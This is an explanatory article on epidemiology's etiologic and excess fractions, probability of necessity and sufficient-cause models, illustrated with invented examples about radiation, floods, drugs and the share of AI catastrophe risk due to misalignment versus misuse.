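# Etiologic and excess fractions: how much of a catastrophe risk is due to one cause

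## What it means to attribute part of a risk to a cause

Attributing part of a risk to a cause means estimating how much of a harm is due to one factor, such as how much lung cancer is due to smoking, or how much of the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is due to systems that pursue the wrong aims. The theory comes mostly from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, where such estimates guide health policy and serve as evidence in lawsuits. Epidemiologists distinguish two quantities that "due to" could refer to. The etiologic fraction is the share of cases that the factor helped to cause, and the excess fraction is the share that would not have happened without it. A factor can have a large etiologic fraction and a small excess fraction, and even plentiful data on risk are not, in general, enough to determine the etiologic fraction.

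Two claims about AI show why the separation matters. One is that misaligned AI plays a part in most of the futures that end in catastrophe. The other is that removing misalignment would avert only a minority of those catastrophes. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm. The claims sound contradictory, but both can be true. Imagine 100 equally likely futures in which a catastrophe happens before 2100, and suppose that a misaligned system helps to bring it about in 80 of them. Suppose also that in 50 of those 80, had the system been aligned, somebody would have misused AI to cause a catastrophe a few years later, still before 2100. Removing misalignment then averts 30 of the 100 catastrophes, although misalignment helped to cause 80. (The numbers are invented, and nothing about the real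 size of the risk follows from them.)

The same arithmetic applies outside AI. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) began with a group of former military personnel who had been exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test, and asked what fraction of the leukemia among them was attributable to the exposure. One could count every veteran whose leukemia the radiation contributed to, or only those who would not have developed leukemia without it. A man who fell ill in the eighth year after the test, but would otherwise have fallen ill in the thirteenth, belongs in the wider count. He belongs in the narrower count only if the study ends before the thirteenth year.

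Three terms help keep such counts apart. The *factor* is the possible cause being assessed (epidemiologists usually say "exposure"), which is radiation for the veterans and misaligned AI in the other example. A *case* is one occurrence of the harm, such as a person who develops leukemia. A catastrophe that can happen only once doesn't produce multiple occurrences to count, so a case there is one possible future in which it happens. The *horizon* is the end of the period in which cases are counted. Greenland and Robins suggest 20 years from the date of the test. By then, the man in the example would have become a case with or without the radiation, but within ten years he would have become a case only with it. A claim that the harm would have happened anyway therefore has to specify by when.

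### Risk with the factor and without it

*Risk* is the proportion of a group who become cases by the end of a given period. In an invented study from *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025), the risk is 39 percent among people with the factor and 30 percent among people without it, a difference of 9 percentage points. The *relative risk* is 39 divided by 30, or 1.3. A relative risk of 1 would mean that the two groups had the same risk.

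The 39 and the 30 come from different people, so the 9-point difference may not be the harm that the factor does. A causal claim compares what happened to the people who had the factor with what would have happened to those same people, over the same period, without it. Suzuki traces this idea, called the counterfactual comparison, back at least to David Hume. We can observe only one side of the comparison, because each person lives through only one of the two histories.

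Suzuki invented the example, so it can include the risk that people with the factor would have run without it. That risk is 34 percent, compared with 30 percent in the other group, so they were more vulnerable to begin with. The factor raised their risk by 5 points. The other 4 points of the gap between the groups come from this initial difference, which epidemiologists call confounding. In a real study, researchers can't observe the 34 percent. They have to estimate it from other people, either by choosing people who resemble the group with the factor or by adjusting the figures to make the groups comparable.

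Suppose both risks are known exactly. We then know how many people are harmed with the factor present and how many would be harmed without it. How the harm comes about in any one person is a separate question, and epidemiologists use a different model for it.

### Sufficient causes

Suzuki associates the counterfactual comparison with the question "what if?" and the sufficient-cause model with "why does it happen?" Kenneth Rothman brought that model into epidemiology in 1976, and it is closely related to J. L. Mackie's work in philosophy. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that together bring about the harm. The set is minimal because if any condition were removed, the rest would not suffice. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*, which people ordinarily just call a cause. Most harms have several sufficient causes, and a given person or place may complete none,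 one, or more than one of them.

In a hypothetical group of riverside towns, each town has a faulty floodgate. A town floods if the river runs high against the faulty gate or if a cloudburst comes while its drains are blocked. The faulty gate is the factor, and it belongs to only the first of these two routes. Over a horizon of 30 years, the high river, the cloudburst and the blocked drains each have a 40 percent chance, independently of one another. By the end of that time, the gate route is complete in 40 percent of the towns, the drain route in 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), and both in 6.4 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The risk of a flood is therefore 40 + 16 − 6.4 = 49.6 percent. With sound gates, only the drain route remains and the risk is 16 percent, so the relative risk is 49.6 / 16 = 3.1.

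The pattern and the 6.4 percent come from *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010), which uses letters instead of towns. Gatto and Campbell call sufficient causes redundant when one individual acquires all the components of two or more of them by the end of the period. A town with redundant causes first floods by whichever route is completed first. If that was the gate route, the faulty gate caused the flood, but a sound gate would only have delayed the town's first flood until the drains failed.

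Gatto and Campbell argue that some redundancy is inevitable wherever a harm has more than one sufficient cause, because a few individuals will complete two of them by chance. Redundancy grows as the components become more common. If the chance of a cloudburst rises to 60 percent, both routes are complete in 9.6 percent of the towns. Redundancy also grows when the routes share a component. If a high river could push water back up through blocked drains without a cloudburst, it would belong to both routes, and both would be complete in 16 percent of the towns. Routes to an AI catastrophe could overlap in the same way. Poor security at an AI developer might help a misaligned system escape control, and might also help a thief steal the system and misuse it.

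The model also shows why the shares of different causes need not add up to 100 percent. If a town flooded through its gate, the flood is wholly due to the gate and also wholly due to the high river, because that route needed both. Greenland and Robins give the example of lung cancer among people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, where the two causes' shares add up to more than 100 percent. Many researchers have found this hard to accept. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes a famous table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, which Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. They wrote that a "neat balance sheet" was inappropriate, but their best estimates added up to 97 percent. Peto's 1985 revision of the table included a total, which he gave as 200 or more.

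Other tables add up to 100 percent because their compilers assign each case to a single cause, as in the Global Burden of Disease, a worldwide tally of ill health and early death. As *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* points out, removing a cause would reduce the loss by exactly the amount listed for it only if the causes were independent, and they rarely are. So if someone attributes 60 percent of AI risk to misalignment, it does not follow that 40 percent is left for misuse and everything else, or that solving misalignment would remove 60 percent of the risk.

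### How the names became confused

According to Krieger, Doll and Jerome Cornfield independently proposed in 1951 to measure the share of disease due to a factor, and Morton Levin did so in 1953 in a paper on lung cancer. Levin's formula uses only the prevalence of the factor and the relative risk, and *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease* describes it as still the most popular. Levin called the result "attributable risk". Greenland and Robins object to this name because the quantity is not itself a risk, and because several widely used textbooks give the same name to the difference between two risks (the 9 points in Suzuki's study). *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*, published after their objection, still mixes the two meanings, crediting Levin with the concept of attributable risk but defining it as one rate minus another.

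Miettinen (1974), in *Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure*, defined the "etiologic fraction" as the fraction of the disease that would not have occurred had the factor been absent from the population. The name comes from etiology, the study of the causes of disease, and suggests a count of the cases that the factor helped to cause. Epidemiologists who distinguish the two now call the quantity Miettinen defined the excess fraction.

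Miettinen's worked example follows the definition and not the name. In a study of coffee and heart attacks, 302 of 440 patients drank one to five cups a day. He calculated that about 185 heart attacks would have been expected in this group at the rates of people who drank no coffee, after adjusting for age, sex and earlier heart attacks. He made the same comparison for heavier drinkers and concluded that 35 percent of all the heart attacks were attributable to coffee, provided that no other difference between drinkers and abstainers affected the rates. The 35 percent is the excess of observed over expected cases. The calculation does not show whether coffee also contributed to some of the expected cases.

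Textbooks of the 1980s switched between the two ideas. Greenland and Robins quote a 1985 book by Miettinen whose verbal definition concerns the cases a factor causes but whose formula counts only the excess cases. They also found both ideas within two pages of Rothman's *Modern Epidemiology* (1986), which refers to the disease that could be prevented by eliminating the exposure and to the proportion of exposed cases whose disease is attributable to it. The confusion is understandable because the two counts are equal when the factor never prevents a case and no case it causes would have come about by another route before the horizon.

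Greenland and Robins traced the trouble to definitions that don't account for when a case occurs. They reserved "etiologic fraction" for the share of cases that the factor helped to cause and "excess fraction" for the share that would not have occurred by the horizon without it, and kept "attributable fraction" as a loose name for the whole family. The family also includes the incidence-density fraction, which is calculated from the rate at which new cases appear at a given time. In general, it equals neither the etiologic fraction nor the excess fraction.

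Researchers have only partly adopted the new names. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* uses the distinction and warns that the two fractions can differ greatly. But Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, a guide to methods, observes that researchers often hope to interpret their result as an etiologic fraction when they have probably calculated an excess fraction. In anything written before 1988, and in much written since, a fraction's name is not a reliable indication of what its author counted, so a reader has to check the definition or the calculation.

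## The excess fraction: cases that would not have happened without the factor

An *excess case* is a case that would not have happened by the horizon if the factor had been absent. The *excess fraction* is the number of excess cases divided by the number of all cases. A person's illness counts as an excess case if that same person would have stayed well until the horizon without the factor. The denominator can be all cases among people who had the factor or all cases in the whole population, so a figure is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which.

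We can sometimes count the excess cases even though we can't tell which cases they are. To do this, we make the *never-preventive assumption*, which statisticians call monotonicity: the factor causes the harm in some people and prevents it in none. Everyone who would have fallen ill without the factor then also falls ill with it, and any further cases are excess cases. In Greenland and Robins's hypothetical example, 24 of the veterans develop leukemia within 20 years, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The other six are excess cases, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent.

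### From two risks to a fraction

Let R₁ be the risk among people with the factor, and R₀ the risk that those same people would have run without it. In a group of N people there are N × R₁ cases, and without the factor there would have been N × R₀. The excess fraction among people with the factor is the difference divided by the first number. N cancels, which leaves

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1) / RR,

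where RR is the relative risk, R₁/R₀. For the veterans it is 24/18, or 1.33, and the formula again gives 25 percent. A relative risk of 2 gives 50 percent, and a relative risk of 10 gives 90 percent.

To get the excess fraction for the whole population, we multiply this result by the proportion of cases who had the factor, since people who never had it can't be excess cases. If half of 1,000 riverside towns from the earlier example have a faulty floodgate, then over 30 years 248 of those 500 towns flood (49.6 percent), and so do 80 of the other 500 (16 percent). With sound gates everywhere, 160 towns would have flooded instead of 328. The 168 excess floods are 68 percent of the floods in towns with faulty gates and 51 percent of all floods.

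Levin's formula reaches the same 51 percent from the proportion of the population with the factor, p, instead of the proportion of cases:

p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)] = (0.5 × 2.1) / (1 + 0.5 × 2.1) = 0.51.

Both versions use the towns with sound gates to estimate what would have happened in the others. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2023), in *Attributable fraction and related measures*, show that Levin's formula, applied to the raw figures, gives the right net reduction in cases only if people without the factor have the same risk that people with it would have had in its absence. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, half of them overweight, 72 of the overweight people and 90 of the others die. The relative risk is 0.8, and Levin's formula gives minus 11 percent, which would mean that being overweight prevented deaths.

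But 200 of the 500 people of normal weight smoke, and only 50 of the 500 who are overweight do. Among smokers and nonsmokers alike, being overweight raises the risk of death by a fifth. If the overweight people had died at the rates of normal-weight people with the same smoking habits, 60 of them would have died instead of 72. The true reduction is 12 of the 162 deaths, or 7.4 percent. Suzuki and Yamamoto warn against the common shortcut of putting the adjusted relative risk of 1.2 into Levin's formula. That gives 9.1 percent, because the formula still treats the two groups as if they had the same underlying risk. Multiplying the proportion of cases who had the factor (72/162) by the excess fraction among them (0.2/1.2) gives the correct 7.4 percent.

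The relative risk must also be a ratio of risks, but many studies report a ratio of *rates*, the speeds at which new cases appear among people who are still well. The two ratios are close when the harm is rare but diverge when it is common. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's remaining lifetime and so doubles a constant death rate. Applying the formula to the rates gives an excess fraction of 50 percent. But by the time 63 percent of the group would have died without the exposure, 86 percent have died with it, so the actual excess fraction is only 27 percent.

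### When the factor also prevents cases

A factor can harm some people and protect others. A faulty floodgate that lets the river in might also let storm water out, sparing a town that a cloudburst would otherwise have flooded. Subtracting the risk without the factor from the risk with it then gives the net change in cases, which is smaller than the number of cases that would not have happened without the factor.

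Suzuki shows how large the gap can be by sorting people into four types, according to what would happen to them with and without the factor. In his hypothetical study, 600 of every 1,000 people have the factor, and those 600 divide as follows.

| Type | With the factor | Without the factor | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Case | Case | 84 |
| Causal | Case | No case | 150 |
| Preventive | No case | Case | 120 |
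| Immune | No case | No case | 246 |

The doomed and causal types produce 234 cases, and the 400 people without the factor have another 120, for a total of 354. If nobody had the factor, the 150 causal people would stay well, but the 120 preventive people would fall ill. The total would drop by 30 cases, or 8.5 percent, to 324. Yet 150 of the 354 cases, or 42.4 percent, would not have happened without the factor.

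The 8.5 percent is the *attributable caseload*, the net proportional fall in cases if the factor were removed. The 42.4 percent is the excess fraction, counted case by case. In symbols, they are

attributable caseload = [P(Y) − P(Y₀)] / P(Y)

excess fraction = [P(Y) − P(Y and Y₀)] / P(Y).

P(Y) is the risk in the population as it is, and P(Y₀) is the risk if nobody had the factor. P(Y and Y₀) is the proportion of people who become cases and would also have done so without the factor. In Suzuki's study these are 0.354, 0.324 and 0.204. The two formulas differ only in the term they subtract. In the first, the 120 people whom the factor protects offset 120 of the 150 whom it harms, while the second leaves out the protected people because they never became cases.

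The names can confuse readers of the literature. Suzuki and Yamamoto call the second quantity the "attributable proportion" and reserve "excess fraction" for a comparison between a population where everyone has the factor and one where nobody does. In the study of overweight people, that comparison gives 17 percent, while the attributable caseload is 7.4 percent.

The excess fraction lies between 0 and 1, but the attributable caseload has no lower limit and is negative when the factor prevents more cases than it causes. Webster (2022) met this problem in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, which estimates how far smoking and body mass index (BMI) contribute to 226 diseases in UK Biobank, a health study of nearly 500,000 people. He found 11 diseases with fractions above one half and a few for which a risk factor appeared protective. He argues that a small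 negative value can represent prevented cases, but that a large one is meaningless because the denominator is the existing number of cases, which a strongly protective factor can make arbitrarily small. He recommends defining the factor as whichever behavior raises the risk, such as *not* taking a drug for high blood pressure.

The two quantities also need different evidence. A comparable group without the factor is enough to estimate the attributable caseload, because it shows how many cases there would have been without the factor. The excess fraction depends on how each person's outcome with the factor relates to that same person's outcome without it. Even a perfect randomized trial of any size can't distinguish a factor that harms 150 people and protects 120 from one that harms 30 and protects nobody, because the case counts in each arm would be the same either way. Under the never-preventive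 assumption, the number of protected people is zero, so the two quantities are equal.

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what people know about the factor from other sources. The assumption could fail for misaligned AI if an aligned system were easier to misuse because it does what its users ask.

### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the same quantity for a single event. His *probability of necessity* is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that the factor was present and the harm happened. For a person picked at random from the cases with the factor, it equals the excess fraction among those cases. *Attributable cases and proportions*, from Resources for Causal Reasoning in Health Services Research, notes that the corresponding quantity for a person picked at random from all cases, with or without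 the factor, is Pearl's *probability of disablement*.

The main result in Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) is that the probability of necessity equals 1 − 1/RR if two conditions hold. People must acquire the factor as if at random, so that the groups with and without it are comparable, and the factor must never prevent the harm. The probability is then identifiable, which means that enough data would fix it uniquely. Tian and Pearl complain that writers on attribution rarely state these conditions when they use the formula.

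If we drop the second condition, the data give only a range:

max(0, R₁ − R₀) / R₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(R₁, 1 − R₀) / R₁.

The lower limit holds because any net rise in risk must come from people whom the factor harmed. When RR is above 1, this limit is 1 − 1/RR, so the probability of necessity is above one half whenever RR is above 2, even if the factor protects some people. The upper limit holds because a case that needed the factor is a person who would have stayed well without it, and only a proportion 1 − R₀ of the group would have done so. If the risk is 80 percent with the factor and 50 percent without it, the probability of necessity lies between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. The limits are *sharp*, meaning that the same data can't support narrower ones without a further assumption.

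For rare harms the range is much less informative, because the upper limit is 100 percent when R₁ and R₀ add up to 1 or less. In Suzuki's study, people with the factor have a risk of 39 percent and would have had a risk of 34 percent without it. This gives a range from 13 to 100 percent. The true value is 64 percent (150 of the 234 cases with the factor), but it can't be calculated from the two risks alone.

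Tian and Pearl also derive a check on the never-preventive assumption. If the assumption holds, the population's actual risk can't be lower than it would be if no one had the factor, or higher than it would be if everyone did. A violation would show that the assumption is false or that the data come from different populations. Passing the check is only weak evidence for the assumption. Suzuki's study passes, with a risk of 32.4 percent if no one has the factor, 35.4 percent in the actual population and 41.4 percent if everyone has it, although the factor protects a fifth of the people who have it.

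A randomized trial and data on people who chose their own treatment can sometimes together settle a question that neither could settle alone. In an example invented by Tian and Pearl, a man dies after choosing to take a painkiller, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. From the trial alone, the drug appears to have been necessary for 2 of every 16 deaths among those who took it, or 12.5 percent. But in a separate study of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 nonusers die.

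According to the trial, if none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 14 in every 1,000 would have died, which makes 28. The nonusers already account for all 28 deaths, so no user would have died without the drug, and both deaths among users needed it. The probability of necessity is 100 percent. Patients who were going to die anyway had avoided the drug, which is why the users' deaths were so few and why the trial's average said so little about them. (The result ignores sampling error, which would matter a great deal with only two deaths.)

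### Harms that come in degrees

These results assume that a harm either happens or doesn't, but many harms have degrees, and a factor can make an outcome worse without being necessary for some lesser version of it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, extend the probability of necessity to outcomes with several ordered levels. They find that comparable groups and the never-preventive assumption are then generally not enough to give a single value. The assumption rules out the factor lowering anyone's outcome, but it leaves open how far the factor raised each person's. To get a single value, they also assume that the factor raises the outcome by at most one level, which data can sometimes refute but never confirm.

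One application of the method uses data on a job training program, with incomes sorted into none, medium (up to $2,650) and high. Assuming that training never lowers anybody's income, 17 percent of the trained people with high incomes would have had a lower income without the program. The data don't show whether that lower income would have been medium or none, so the share who would have had none could be anything from 0 to 17 percent. The one-level assumption sets this share to zero. Without either assumption, the share who would have had a lower income could be anything from 17 to 88 percent.

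For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure or financial loss, *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, one for the harm that happened and one for what would have counted as avoiding it. For the floods, we could ask what share of the towns that had at least two meters of water would have had less than one meter with a sound gate. Suppose 40 percent of the towns with faulty gates reach at least two meters. With sound gates, 10 percent would reach at least two meters and 20 percent would reach at least one. If a faulty gate never lowers the water, the paper's formulas give a share between 50 and 75 percent. Without that assumption, the upper limit rises to 100 percent and the lower limit stays at 50.

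When the two thresholds are the same, the outcome is again yes or no, and the earlier formula applies. With both thresholds at two meters, the formula gives 1 − 10/40, or 75 percent. Chaoge and colleagues also show how to narrow the range by assuming a relationship between a person's two possible outcomes, for example that people who do badly with the factor would also tend to do badly without it. This assumption replaces the never-preventive one and may be easier to defend, but no data can verify it directly because nobody is observed both with and without the factor.

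### What the value depends on

Whether a case is an excess case depends on the time horizon, as it did for the veteran whose leukemia the radiation brought forward by five years. For a harm that everyone eventually suffers, the excess fraction shrinks to zero as the horizon moves later. Greenland and Robins consider people born in the United States in 1860 who developed rabies, and count deaths within 120 years of infection. Rabies killed essentially all of them, but they would all have died by then anyway, so the excess fraction is zero.

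The excess fraction can fall substantially well before the harm is inevitable. If the towns' 40 percent chances of a high river, a cloudburst and blocked drains stay the same for another 30 years, each chance rises to 64 percent over the full 60 years. The excess fraction among towns with faulty gates then falls from 68 to 48 percent, because more of them also have both a cloudburst and blocked drains. The time horizon can matter much less for rarer harms. Webster writes his fraction as a function of age but finds that, for most diseases in UK Biobank, it hardly changes over most of a typical lifespan.

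The excess fraction also depends on the other causes present in the population. The gene for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, can lead to severe intellectual disability only when the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. Greenland and Robins note that the gene's excess fraction approaches zero where everybody eats a diet low in phenylalanine. Causes that can produce the outcome without the factor also lower the fraction. If the chance of a cloudburst rises from 40 to 60 percent over the original 30 years, the excess fraction for faulty gates falls from 68 to 56 percent. A figure from one population or decade may therefore be wrong for another.

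Finally, the excess fraction depends on what "without the factor" means. Webster compares the existing population with one in which everybody has a chosen baseline value, such as never having smoked. The World Health Organization's version of the formula allows a comparison with any other distribution of the factor, including one in which some people still smoke. Suppose that a third of a population doesn't smoke, a third smokes lightly at twice the nonsmokers' risk, and a third smokes heavily at three times the nonsmokers' risk. There would have been 50 percent fewer cases if nobody had smoked, but only 17 percent fewer if the heavy smokers had smoked lightly instead.

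The same choice of replacement arises for AI. In the example of 100 futures, replacing the misaligned system with an aligned one averted 30 catastrophes, but in 50 futures somebody misused the aligned system and caused a catastrophe anyway. With no advanced AI at all, those 50 catastrophes would not have happened through AI misuse, and the excess fraction could have been as high as 80 percent.

An excess fraction compares the cases that occurred over a period with those that would have occurred over the same period without the factor. Suzuki and Yamamoto point out that this definition does not refer to the future, though people often read the fraction as a forecast of what they would gain by removing the factor now. That forecast is sound only if the risk without the factor stays the same in the period to come.

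## The etiologic fraction: cases the factor helped to cause

The etiologic fraction counts all *etiologic cases*, those that the factor helped to cause. Unlike the excess fraction, it includes people whom the factor harmed but who would have become cases before the horizon anyway.

Greenland and Robins define both fractions by how the factor changed when each case happened, if it did. They assume that each person would become a case at a definite time with the factor, and at a definite time or never without it. (They report parallel results for a model in which the factor only changes people's chances.) Under this assumption, people who had the factor and became cases by the horizon fall into three types.

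| Type | What the factor did | Etiologic case? | Excess case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Made no difference to when the case happened | No | No |
| 1 | Brought forward a case that would have happened by the horizon anyway | Yes | No |
| 2 | Produced a case that would otherwise have happened after the horizon or never | Yes | Yes |

Let A₀, A₁ and A₂ be the numbers of each type, and M the number of all cases, including any among people who never had the factor. Then

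excess fraction = A₂ / M

etiologic fraction = (A₁ + A₂) / M.

Every excess case is also an etiologic case, because a factor that moves a case from after the horizon to before it makes the case happen earlier. Type 1 cases, called *redundant cases*, are etiologic but not excess, because the factor caused them but another route would have produced them before the horizon anyway. Their share, A₁/M, equals the etiologic fraction minus the excess fraction. In the example of 100 futures, misalignment's etiologic fraction is 80 percent and its excess fraction is 30 percent, and the 50 redundant catastrophes account for the difference.

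In many outbreaks of food poisoning, nobody could have caught the illness without eating the contaminated food. These outbreaks have no redundant cases, so the etiologic and excess fractions are both 100 percent.

### Earlier by seconds or by decades

Greenland and Robins test the definition on a soldier at the Battle of the Somme. A machine-gun bullet kills him instantly, and ten seconds later an artillery shell explodes in his trench. If the factor is being hit by a machine-gun bullet, he is an etiologic case, because the bullet killed him. This is true whether the shell would have killed him ten seconds later or he would have lived for another 70 years. With a horizon at the end of the battle, he is an excess case only if he would have survived the battle without the bullet.

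Now suppose the factor is the shell, which would have killed him if the bullet hadn't. The shell didn't affect when he died, so he is not an etiologic case of it. He isn't an excess case either, since the bullet would have killed him without the shell. A count of excess cases would therefore attribute his death in battle to neither weapon, even though its cause is known, while a count of etiologic cases would attribute it to the bullet.

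In the rabies example, the excess fraction for deaths within 120 years is zero, but the etiologic fraction is 100 percent, because rabies brought forward essentially every victim's death. A later horizon can turn an excess case into a redundant one, but the factor still helped to cause it. Suppose the factor made someone ill in year 10. At a horizon of 25 years, that person is an excess case only if they would otherwise have become ill after year 25 or not at all, but they are an etiologic case at any horizon from year 10 onward.

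According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts use a similar test, treating an exposure as a contributory cause if, without it, the event would have happened later or not at all. The *probability of causation* is the probability that the factor was a contributory cause of a particular person's case. For a person picked at random from the cases with the factor, it equals the etiologic fraction among those cases. The probability of causation is easy to confuse with Pearl's probability of necessity, which corresponds to the excess fraction. If the shell would have killed the soldier later in the battle, the bullet's probability of causation is 1, but its probability of necessity for his death by the end of the battle is 0.

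The etiologic fraction does not depend on how much earlier the factor made each case happen, so it does not measure how much harm the factor did. If a factor made every death in a population happen ten seconds earlier, its etiologic fraction would be 100 percent.

The definition also leaves out cases that the factor made worse but not earlier. Greenland and Robins mention compensation for pneumoconiosis, a group of lung diseases caused by dust, where severity can be crucial. They suggest treating each degree of severity as a separate event with its own time. A factor that speeds up the change from mild to severe disease then helps to cause the severe disease, even if it didn't affect when the mild disease started.

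The same distinction applies to protective factors. Suppose 100 towns would flood within 30 years without a new pump. The pump keeps 30 of them dry for the whole period, delays the flood in 20, and has no effect on the other 50. It prevents 30 percent of the floods within the 30 years but protects 50 percent of the towns for at least some time.

### Which route came first

Gatto and Campbell restate the definitions in terms of sufficient causes. A case is etiologic if the first sufficient cause that the person completed included the factor. It is also redundant if the person later completed, before the horizon, a sufficient cause that didn't include the factor. Otherwise it is an excess case. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching with the model, likewise treats the first set of components to be completed as responsible for the outcome. (Gatto and Campbell number their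 types differently from Greenland and Robins. Their type 1 is a case that the factor did not cause, and their type 2 is any etiologic case.)

Of the 500 riverside towns with faulty floodgates, 248 flood within 30 years, and 32 of those complete both the gate route and the drain route. Suppose the gate route came first in 20 of those 32.

| Routes completed within 30 years | Number of towns | Etiologic case? | Excess case? |
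|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 168 | Yes | Yes |
| Gate first, drains later | 20 | Yes | No |
| Drains first, gate later | 12 | No | No |
| Drains only | 48 | No | No |
| Neither | 252 | Not a case | Not a case |

The etiologic fraction among the towns with faulty gates is 188/248, or 76 percent. The excess fraction is 168/248, or 68 percent, as before. The difference is the 20 redundant floods. If the gate route had come first in all 32 towns, the etiologic fraction would have been 81 percent, but the number of floods and the excess fraction would have been the same.

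Extending the horizon from 30 to 60 years reclassifies some of the original floods. If the chances of a cloudburst and of blocked drains stay the same, about 50 of the 168 towns that completed only the gate route in the first 30 years will complete the drain route in the second 30, so their original floods change from excess cases to redundant ones. All 188 floods that the faulty gates caused in the first 30 years remain etiologic cases.

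Gatto and Campbell also express the distinction as two relative risks. The usual one divides the 248 floods by the 80 that would have happened by year 30 with sound gates, which gives 3.1. The etiologic one divides them by the 60 that would have happened *at the moment they did* with sound gates, which gives 4.1. The formula 1 − 1/RR converts these to the excess fraction of 68 percent and the etiologic fraction of 76 percent. A study that compares groups at the end of a period estimates the usual relative risk, which Gatto and Campbell regard as an underestimate of the etiologic one.

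The etiologic fraction ignores what would have happened later, but it still depends on the other causes in the population. If cloudbursts were more frequent, more towns would flood through their drains before the river reached the gates, so a smaller share of floods would be due to the gates. The fraction also depends on how common the causes that act together with the factor are. Where diets are low in phenylalanine, the etiologic fraction for the phenylketonuria gene approaches zero, as does its excess fraction.

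### Ties, overtaken routes and delayed cases

Sometimes two routes are completed at the same instant. Suppose again that a high river can push water up through blocked drains. If a town has both blocked drains and a faulty gate when the river rises, the river completes both routes at once. Gatto and Campbell follow philosophers in calling this over-determination, and in using pre-emption for cases where one route is completed first. Over-determination happens when the routes share a component that arrives last. Routes with no shared component can tie only by chance.

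The definitions give conflicting answers about a tie. The faulty gate was part of one of the first routes to be completed, which suggests that it helped to cause the flood. But the town would have flooded at the same moment with a sound gate, so the gate had no effect by Greenland and Robins's test. Gatto and Campbell treat "took part in the first completed route" and "was necessary for the harm to happen when it did" as equivalent, but these conditions differ in a tie. Oddly, under the timing test only the river caused the flood, not the faulty gate or the blocked drains. Anyone who expects many ties therefore needs to decide in advance how to count them.

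Cases are easier to classify when another cause acts first. In 12 of the towns, the drains caused the first flood before the river rose against the faulty gate. The gate would have flooded these towns if the drains had not, but it played no part in the first flood. These are not etiologic cases for the gate, for the same reason that the shell did not kill the soldier. Neither fraction counts them, so they don't affect the gap between the two.

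The hardest case is a factor that causes a harm and also delays it. Greenland and Robins's three types do not cover this case, and Gatto and Campbell exclude factors that both cause and prevent. Suppose, as before, that a faulty gate can also let storm water out. In year 5, a cloudburst would have flooded one town if its gate had been sound, but the water escaped through the faulty gate. In year 12, the river ran high, came in through the same gate and flooded the town. The faulty gate caused this flood, but with a sound gate the town would have flooded seven years earlier.

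Suzuki distinguishes two versions of the etiologic fraction. The *accelerating* etiologic proportion is the share of cases that the factor made happen earlier. The *total* etiologic proportion is the share of cases that the factor actually caused, whether it made them happen earlier or later. The town's flood in year 12 counts only toward the total proportion.

The two versions can differ only if some routes to a case need the factor's absence. Other routes need the factor, and the rest work either way. Each of these three kinds would be complete at some time, and those three times and the horizon can fall in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. In a person who has the factor, it is the actual cause of the case if the route that needs it comes before both the horizon and the route that works either way, as it does in eight of the 24 orders. In six of the eight, the route that needs the factor also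 comes before the one that needs its absence, so the factor made the case happen sooner. In the other two, the route that needs the factor's absence would have come first, so the factor caused the case but delayed it. The 24 orders are not equally likely, so these counts are not probabilities.

Every excess case is one that the factor made happen sooner, so the excess fraction can't be larger than the accelerating etiologic fraction, which can't be larger than the total etiologic fraction. The attributable caseload can't be larger than the excess fraction. Suzuki and Yamamoto therefore describe a positive attributable caseload as a lower bound on the etiologic fraction, not an estimate of it. In Suzuki's hypothetical study, this lower bound is 8.5 percent, but the excess fraction gives a higher one of 42.4 percent.

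### People who are susceptible to the factor

The share of people who are susceptible to a factor is another quantity. Greenland and Robins count people as susceptible if, given that they have the factor and nothing else causes the harm first, a route that includes the factor would be complete by the horizon. Of the 500 towns with faulty gates, 200 are susceptible: the 168 that completed only the gate route, the 20 in which the gate route finished before the drain route, and the 12 in which the drain route finished first.

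The 12 overtaken towns are susceptible but are not etiologic cases. The susceptible proportion also has a different denominator, because it is a share of all people, not only of those who became cases. For these towns it is 200/500, or 40 percent, while the etiologic fraction is 76 percent. Everybody could be susceptible to a factor that caused no cases, if something else always harmed them first.

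"Susceptible" has a narrower meaning in some of the literature, including Miettinen's 1985 book and other work by Greenland and Robins. There it means a person who would be an excess case if the factor were present. Only 168 of the 500 towns are susceptible in that sense.

### Does the definition need sufficient causes?

Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, doubts that explaining the distinction takes anything deeper than *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to a person with the factor and without it. His example is a woman from Gatto and Campbell's hypothetical study of 200 people. She has a gene deletion and develops liver cancer at the end of year 4, but without the deletion she would have developed it at the end of year 8. The deletion affected her, because it brought her cancer forward by four years. It increased her risk of developing cancer within six years, but not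 within two or twelve. Poole accepts the term "redundancy" but complains that it doesn't convey how much the phenomenon depends on a researcher's arbitrary choice of period.

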